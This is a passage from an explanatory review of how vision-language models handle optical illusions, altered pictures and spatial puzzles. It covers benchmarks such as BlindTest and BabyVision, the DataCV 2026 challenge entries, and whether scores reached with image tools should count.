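Recall explains only part of the problem. In another experiment with the animals, the researchers showed o4-mini a labelled picture of a five-legged animal and hinted that the next one also had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. Most of its answers were now wrong in some other way, so o4-mini still couldn't count the legs once it no longer relied on the usual number.

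GPT-4.1's score rose much more, from 9.52% to 60.81%, after it was shown a five-legged example. The increase may not reflect a real benefit, because about three quarters of the animals in the test have five legs, so always answering "five" would have scored about 75%.

The extra legs are visible enough for a VLM to count. Moondream, a two-billion-parameter model that can mark the location of each object it counts, got 74.36% of the animals right. Molmo-72B got 90.11% right when it marked the legs, but 48.90% overall, because it often answered without marking them. The large commercial models of the time therefore did not reliably locate each leg, though a much smaller model can learn to do so.

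Vo's team also tested whether the vision encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, picks up an animal's extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The full model scored 49.71% because it almost always answered "four". The team concludes that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

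The generator had edited every five-legged picture to add the fifth leg, which weakens this evidence, because a classifier with thousands of training examples could have learned to recognise traces of the editing instead of counting legs. A second test used plain rectangles drawn by code, which have no such traces. The classifier distinguished four from five with 99.42% accuracy, but the full model's accuracy was 65.52%. So this model fails to use information from its encoder even when there is no well-known answer to recall.

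Like the models, people can give the usual answer when they see a picture too briefly, but they correct this error by looking longer. Seventy-eight volunteers saw animals from the collection for between 0.2 and 2 seconds and then chose a number from a list. At 0.2 seconds, they answered correctly for 50.00% of the altered animals and gave the usual number for 34.44%. At two seconds, they answered correctly for 93.75%. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised their average over all topics by just 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70.

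### Touching circles and crossing lines

Other puzzles have no misleading surroundings or altered facts and require only a fine spatial judgement, such as whether two circles touch. The best-known collection of these is BlindTest. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, using drawings of simple shapes to test GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are now far out of date, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

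| Task | Guessing | Mean of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33.33% | 56.84% | 75.36% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.00% | 86.70% | 90.82% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.77% | 79.36% | 87.88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.00% | 39.44% | 66.46% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.00% | 30.99% | 77.71% |
| Count nested squares | 25.00% | 74.99% | 92.08% |
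| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.55% | 47.35% | 74.26% |
| Count the paths between two stations | 33.33% | 48.90% | 58.19% |

The overall mean was 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. The team expected people to score 100% but didn't report testing any.

GPT-4o was right about 98% of the time when two circles clearly overlapped, but only 18% of the time when they were separated by a gap of one twentieth of their diameter, where it usually reported contact. In the smallest pictures, that gap is three to five pixels wide, a fraction of the width of a typical image patch. Low resolution can't be the full explanation, though, because the models did about equally well on pictures three times as wide.

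The team suspects that the errors occur because the encoder processes the picture before the model processes the question, so the encoder can't give extra attention to the space between the circles. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

In one task, models count between five and nine overlapping circles, arranged in two rows like the famous Olympic rings. A model that always answered "five" would score 20%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 20.25%.

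The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected to the title in a blog post also called *Vision language models are blind*. The version of the paper he read compared the models to a short-sighted person at best, and to a clever blind person making guesses at worst. Willison found the failures interesting and worth knowing about, but thought they didn't justify such a sweeping conclusion. He compared that conclusion to calling language models useless because they can't count the letters in a word.

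The results support him. The four models could all read the words and recognise a circle when each appeared alone, and they scored well above guessing on average. The conference version of the paper kept the title, but its abstract claims only that models struggle with precise spatial information when shapes overlap or are close together. That claim fits the data, but it soon became outdated for models with image tools. Vo and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 result that o3 and o4-mini reach 90% on BlindTest when they can crop and zoom.

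### Puzzles from children's books

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) present BabyVision, a set of 388 questions of 22 types. The puzzles include matching an object to its shadow, following tangled lines, finding the one picture that differs, and counting the blocks in a drawing of a stack. They took puzzles from textbooks and developmental tests for children under 12, then searched the internet for similar ones. They removed pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. About two thirds of the questions have no answer options, which makes guessing harder.

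In January 2026, adults scored 94.1% on a set of visual tasks, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. No model exceeded 20.5% at counting blocks, a task people did perfectly.

In some of these puzzles, lines that cross a path can mislead the viewer, as an illusion does. In most of them, though, nothing makes the picture look different from what it is. They are hard because the solver has to keep track of many similar details or imagine an object from another side. A low score therefore isn't evidence either way about whether a model is susceptible to illusions.

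The adults got only 80% of the "find the same" questions and 87.5% of the "find the different" questions right, so the paper's claim that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly can't be true of all of them. The scores for single types are rough, because there are about 18 questions per type on average and one question can be worth more than five percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3% on one type of line-following puzzle and 13.2% on another, where GPT-5.2 got 31.6%.

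Scores have risen quickly since then for at least some models. The newest scores come from the model card that Alibaba's Qwen team published for Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. Some models could run code while solving the puzzles.

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – |

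Without code, Qwen3.8-27B scores 16 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro did in January and 28 points lower than adults. With code, it scores within nine points of adults. The claim that the best models can't solve half of these puzzles is therefore out of date.

Qwen3.8-27B scored more than twice as high without code as Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same number of parameters. Its vision didn't improve that much in general, since its score on ERQA, a test of visual reasoning for robots, rose only from 62.5% to 65.5%. This suggests the newer model had more practice with this kind of puzzle or learned a better method for it. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.5 had in January.

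The leading commercial models from the second half of 2026 appear to have no published scores on VIA-Bench, BabyVision or the tests with altered pictures of animals and logos, so it is unknown whether they would now notice, for example, a fifth leg added to an animal.

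## What changes when the model may edit or measure the image

Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 points higher on BabyVision when it could run code. On classical illusions, a model that can run code can measure the drawing to the pixel instead of judging it by eye, and the parts of the drawing that cause the illusion don't affect the measurement. A score on such a test is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state whether the model could measure the image, edit it or only look at it.

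### Counting the pixels of a shaft

A model that can run code could settle an altered Müller-Lyer figure with a few lines of it. The program marks every dark pixel and finds the longest unbroken run of dark pixels in each row. The shafts produce by far the longest runs, and the length of each is:

length = last column − first column + 1

Suppose the shaft with outward fins runs from column 450 to column 749, and the one with arrowheads runs from column 435 to column 764. Their lengths are 300 and 330 pixels, so they are unequal. The fins slant away from the row, so they add at most a few pixels to the measured length, whichever way they point. This program doesn't use a memorized textbook answer, and the original, altered and reversed figures and the control images are all equally easy for it to measure.

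The checker shadow takes even less work, since the program only has to read one pixel from each square. In the little-known Watanabe illusion, people misjudge which dot a sloping line would hit. The line rises 0.43 pixels for every pixel across, so one multiplication gives its height at the dots.

Telling a model to measure an image has little effect if it has no means of doing so. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, the correct answer was dot 1, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average answer was 5.45. The average was 5.20 when the prompt told the model to ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's pixel-level geometry, and 5.10 when it had the model reason about the picture in steps. The researchers also tried 390 preambles, including some that cast the model as a sniper or an octopus, and the averages stayed between 5.5 and 6.4. The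 average came close to the correct dot, at 1.35, only when the prompt gave away the answer.

Editing an image with a generator is no substitute for measuring it either. When the same researchers asked ChatGPT to add a star to the dot that the line would hit, it reproduced the line's angle almost exactly but wrongly put the star near the sixth dot. This was a single picture, but it shows that a model can redraw a figure accurately and still misjudge it.

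### The rules of the DataCV Challenge

The best-documented attempts to help models with altered illusions come from a competition that DataCV (2026) ran in February 2026. The first track used yes/no questions about original and altered figures from VI-Probe, and the second used multiple-choice questions from VIA-Bench. Competitors could not retrain the model, but they could write prompts, add worked examples, vary their method by question type and give the model tools.

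According to *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, by Xuesong Wang and Harry Wang, the first track also forbade deterministic measurement, meaning computing lengths or colours and deriving the answer by a fixed rule. Without this ban, a team could have won by having the VLM merely report the result of the pixel counter described above.

The organisers averaged the accuracy on the two kinds of figure:

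score = (accuracy on originals + accuracy on altered figures) / 2

The correct answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered figure, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50%.

### A different edit for each illusion

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, published in May 2026 by Junli Zha and colleagues at SF Technology, reports one of the highest scores. Their program uses keywords in the question, such as "length" or "parallel", to classify the illusion as one of seven types. It then weakens that illusion by editing the picture before Claude Opus 4.6 receives it.

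In the Poggendorff figure, a slanting line passes behind a bar, and its two visible parts don't seem to line up. In the café wall illusion, shifted rows of dark and light tiles make parallel lines look tilted.

| Illusion | What the program does to the picture | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | Isolates the two discs, mirrors one and lays it over the other | Whether a ring shows around the edge |
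| Colour contrast | Puts the two patches side by side on plain grey and strengthens the colours | Whether the patches match |
| Hering and Wundt | Keeps only the red lines and adds a straight grid | Whether the lines follow the grid |
| Poggendorff | Fits a line to one visible part and extends it across the bar | Whether the extension meets the other part |
| Café wall | Adds ten straight vertical lines | Whether the gaps stay constant |
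| Müller-Lyer | Usually nothing | Which answer fits the prompt's instructions |

The program asks Claude for five answers to each question and takes the majority. It got 98.57% of the originals and 82.38% of the altered figures right, for a score of 90.48%. Zha's team reports that this was 0.47 points behind first place.

The team says the test had 630 images, but its percentages fit 210 originals and 210 altered figures, so the organisers may have scored only 420. If so, the gap to first place was two images. Claude also made 37 of its 40 errors on altered figures, so when it was wrong, it still usually gave the textbook answer.

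### What the edits contributed

Zha and colleagues tested earlier versions of the system on 63 of the test images, which they had labelled themselves, and submitted some versions to the competition's server to be scored on the full test.

| Version | Sample | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits and a simple prompt | 77.77% | 56.67% |
| + plain grey backgrounds | 81.0% | – |
| + highlighted targets | 84.12% | – |
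| + reference lines | 87.30% | 73.10% |
| + special prompts and five votes | 98.41% | 90.48% |

On the full test, the better edits added 16 points and the prompts and votes added 17, although the team calls the edits the core driver of the improvement. Part of the last gain may come from a better model, because the team ran its full pipeline on GLM-4.6V before moving to Claude, and the paper doesn't state which model produced the earlier rows.

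Each of the three improvements to the edits added exactly two correct answers on the sample, too few to rank them. The sample was also much easier than the full test: the first version scored 21 points higher on it. Because the team compared versions on the sample, some of their choices may suit only those 63 images. The 98.41% score is therefore a poor estimate of how well the system works.

The comparison with simpler methods has similar problems. Claude scored 62.75% when the team just asked it the question, 66.67% with four worked examples, 68.63% with step-by-step reasoning, and 72.55% when that reasoning was combined with repeated votes. Prompting it to compare the image with a blurred copy gave 70.59%, and general sharpening with extra contrast gave 74.51%. The team concludes that changing the image works better than changing the prompt. But these percentages fit a set of 51 images,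 not 63, and in a set that size the best simple method beat the next best by one image.

### What a score of 90% shows

The Müller-Lyer prompt is the weakest part of the system as a test of vision. It names the illusion, states which line appears longer and adds, "Only answer NOT EQUAL if the difference is truly dramatic". A model that followed this instruction would wrongly call shafts of 300 and 330 pixels equal. The instruction can still raise the score if the shafts in most of the altered figures differ by much more than that. It therefore gives the model information about how the organisers made the test that isn't in the picture. A user with a new drawing wouldn't know what threshold to set, and if the illusion were reversed, the prompt would be wrong about which line appears longer.

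Müller-Lyer figures make up 120 of the 630 images. Zha's team doesn't break the final score down by illusion, so the prompt may have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

For other illusions, the edits remove much of what makes the figure hard. The Poggendorff figure tests whether the viewer can continue a line behind a bar. The program does this by fitting a line to the red pixels, so the model only has to see whether two lines meet. If one Ebbinghaus disc is 100 pixels across and the other 110, laying one over the other produces a ring five pixels wide, and the model no longer has to compare two sizes in misleading surroundings.

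Zha's team argues that this is within the rules because the edits only add visual cues and the VLM always makes the final judgement. That is a fair reading of a ban on deterministic answers, but a correct answer then shows only that Claude can spot a ring or a gap, which doesn't require resisting the Ebbinghaus or Poggendorff illusion. Shrinking a picture to reveal a hidden word is a less drastic aid, because the same operation works on every picture, wherever the word is, while Zha's program depends on the type of illusion and which objects matter.

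The system got 82% of the altered figures right, whereas a model that gave the textbook answer would get none, so recall does not have to determine the answer. The team showed examples to Claude Opus, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked how to weaken each illusion. About 60% of the final methods, including the overlaid discs, started as the models' suggestions. These models could describe a way around an illusion, even though Claude did poorly when it had only the original picture.

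### Two claims to second place

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shortcuts*, also report placing second in the first track, but with a much lower score of 69.05%. None of the nine teams in their table scored near 90%, and even the version of Zha's system without the special prompts and votes would have ranked first among them.

| Entry | Originals | Altered figures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
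| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Zha and colleagues | 98.57% | 82.38% | 90.48% |
| First in Guo's table | 81.43% | 61.90% | 71.67% |
| Guo and colleagues | 70.48% | 67.62% | 69.05% |
| Seventh in Guo's table | 83.33% | 34.76% | 59.05% |

In the final ranking, Wang and Wang came first, Guo's team second and a team led by Yiming Zhang third. Zha's team isn't among the three. The workshop's home page (DataCV, 2026) links to the results of a check of competitors' code, which might explain how the order changed. Zha's team could be missing for many reasons, such as a missed deadline, so its absence isn't evidence that it broke the rule on measurement. The team's paper appears in the official proceedings, CVF's *The 5th DataCV Workshop and Challenge* (2026), alongside Wang and Wang's.

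Instead of editing pictures, Guo's team prompted the model not to estimate lengths, angles or counts, to separate the objects in question from the background, and to consider the opposite answer before committing to one. Scores on the original and altered figures differed by only three points, an unusually small gap. However, the prompt's contribution is unknown because the paper doesn't name the model or give its score without the prompt. The ranking also partly reflects differences between models, not just methods, because Zha's team used Claude Opus 4.6 while Wang and Wang used Google's Gemini Flash models.

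The ban on numbers makes sense for a model that can only view the image. If such a model writes that a line is 212 pixels long, the number is probably made up. But a model that can run code can measure the line, and the ban would remove its most reliable way of answering.

### The agent that drew the line and missed the curve

Wang and Wang let the model edit the picture. Their agent could draw lines, rectangles and circles, crop a region, and put two crops side by side. They gave it a long prompt with instructions to identify the type of question and a recommended series of steps for each type. Every edit produced a new picture and left the old ones available, and the agent had up to ten rounds before it had to answer.

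For the Hering figure, the recommended steps were to draw a straight reference line at the height of the tested line and then zoom in on both. The agent usually placed the reference line correctly. In altered figures, where the tested line really was curved, the crop showed it bending away from the reference, but the agent often still answered that it was straight.

Wang and Wang conclude that the model's expectations about Hering figures overrode the evidence it had produced. This is plausible, given how models without tools behave on such figures, but another explanation is possible. Placing the reference line requires only one number, its height, and the drawing tool guarantees that the line is straight. The model could produce a perfect picture without being able to see the bend in it. The researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the model the same crop in a new conversation,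 with the radiating lines removed and no mention of an illusion. If it then noticed the bend, its expectations had caused the error. They also don't report how often the model missed the bend.

Another way to find out whether a model uses the pictures it makes is to tamper with them. *See2Think* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B on 1,200 visual problems. When the model requests an edit, a separate program secretly changes a detail that matters for the answer and returns a natural-looking picture. A model that relies on this picture should change its answer. In a Hering test, for example, the program could straighten the curved line in the crop it returns.

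The second example from Wang and Wang is weaker. On a colour question in the other track, a tool returned the codes #8F8F8F and #909090 for two regions. These are grey levels 143 and 144 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference nobody could see in ordinary conditions. The model noted the difference and then called the colours "effectively the same", which the researchers treat as a failure to draw the right conclusion from the numbers.

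A measured difference in colour may not be real. Wang and Wang found that JPEG compression can shift the average colour of a region by several levels, so two regions drawn in the same colour can produce different colour codes. In some of those cases the model made the opposite mistake and reported that the colours really differed. Whoever measures the image must therefore still decide how large a difference counts. The right answer may be unclear for a compressed copy from the web, even though it is clear for a drawing made with known settings.

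The top score in Guo's table, 71.67%, presumably belongs to Wang and Wang, although their paper gives no overall score. If so, the winning agent still missed 38% of the alterations, even though it had tools that could draw a straight line next to a curved one.

### Models with their own image tools

Some commercial models can edit and measure pictures without tools from an outside team. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a version of the model that writes Python code to crop, rotate or mark up a picture, or to calculate from it, then looks at the result before answering. In one demonstration, it counts the digits on a hand by drawing a numbered box around each. Google reports that using code improves quality by 5% to 10% on most vision benchmarks.

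When Google introduced the feature in January 2026, the model zoomed in on small details without being told to, but often needed an explicit request before it would rotate a picture or use one for a calculation. In an illusion test, a model that can measure the image may therefore skip measuring and give a remembered answer, especially if the illusion is famous.

No published study appears to have let the leading models of late 2026 use code or image tools on altered illusions. The newest test of classical figures, by Watanabe, asked for one-word answers, but he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help write the program that draws his 25 illusions. A model that can help write code to draw lines of a chosen length can very probably write code to measure them in a clean drawing. It would be more interesting, and easy, to test whether it measures them when someone simply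 asks if they are equal.

### Whether tools should count

The case for counting answers reached with tools is that people use complete systems. An engineer who asks whether two lines on a plan are the same length wants the right answer, whether it comes from a vision encoder or a pixel count. People also use rulers when accuracy matters. Recognising that a picture may mislead and choosing to measure it is a sensible response, and a test without tools would miss it.

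The opposing argument is that illusion tests were meant to show how a model sees, which a correct pixel count doesn't do. DataCV held the contest for this reason, and the contest's stated aims include methods that "better reflect direct visual perception". The distinction also matters in practice, because the program for the Müller-Lyer figure relies on the drawing having dark lines on a plain background. In a photograph of a building, the model first has to find the two edges and their ends among shadows, windows and cables, and code that measures the wrong edge gives a precise but wrong answer. A perfect score on clean drawings wouldn't show that the model can find the right edges in a photograph.

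Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. A score with tools is evidence about what the system can do for a user, while a score without them is evidence about the model's vision. Neither is evidence for the other. Zha's 90.48% doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 sees illusions correctly, and GPT-5's 4.45% on VI-Probe's altered figures doesn't show that a system built on GPT-5 would get such questions wrong. Researchers could avoid the confusion by running the same model on the same pictures with and without tools, and by publishing a record of the tools it used. They should also state who chose the edits, because an agent that decides to overlay two discs has done more than one that receives them already overlaid.

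Measurement also can't answer every question people ask about a picture. In a photograph of a real chessboard, a light square in shadow and a dark square in sunlight may have identical pixel values. A robot that relied on those values would report that neither square is darker, although one has darker paint and looks darker to anyone in the room. To pick the darker square, the robot has to account for the shadow, as human vision does.
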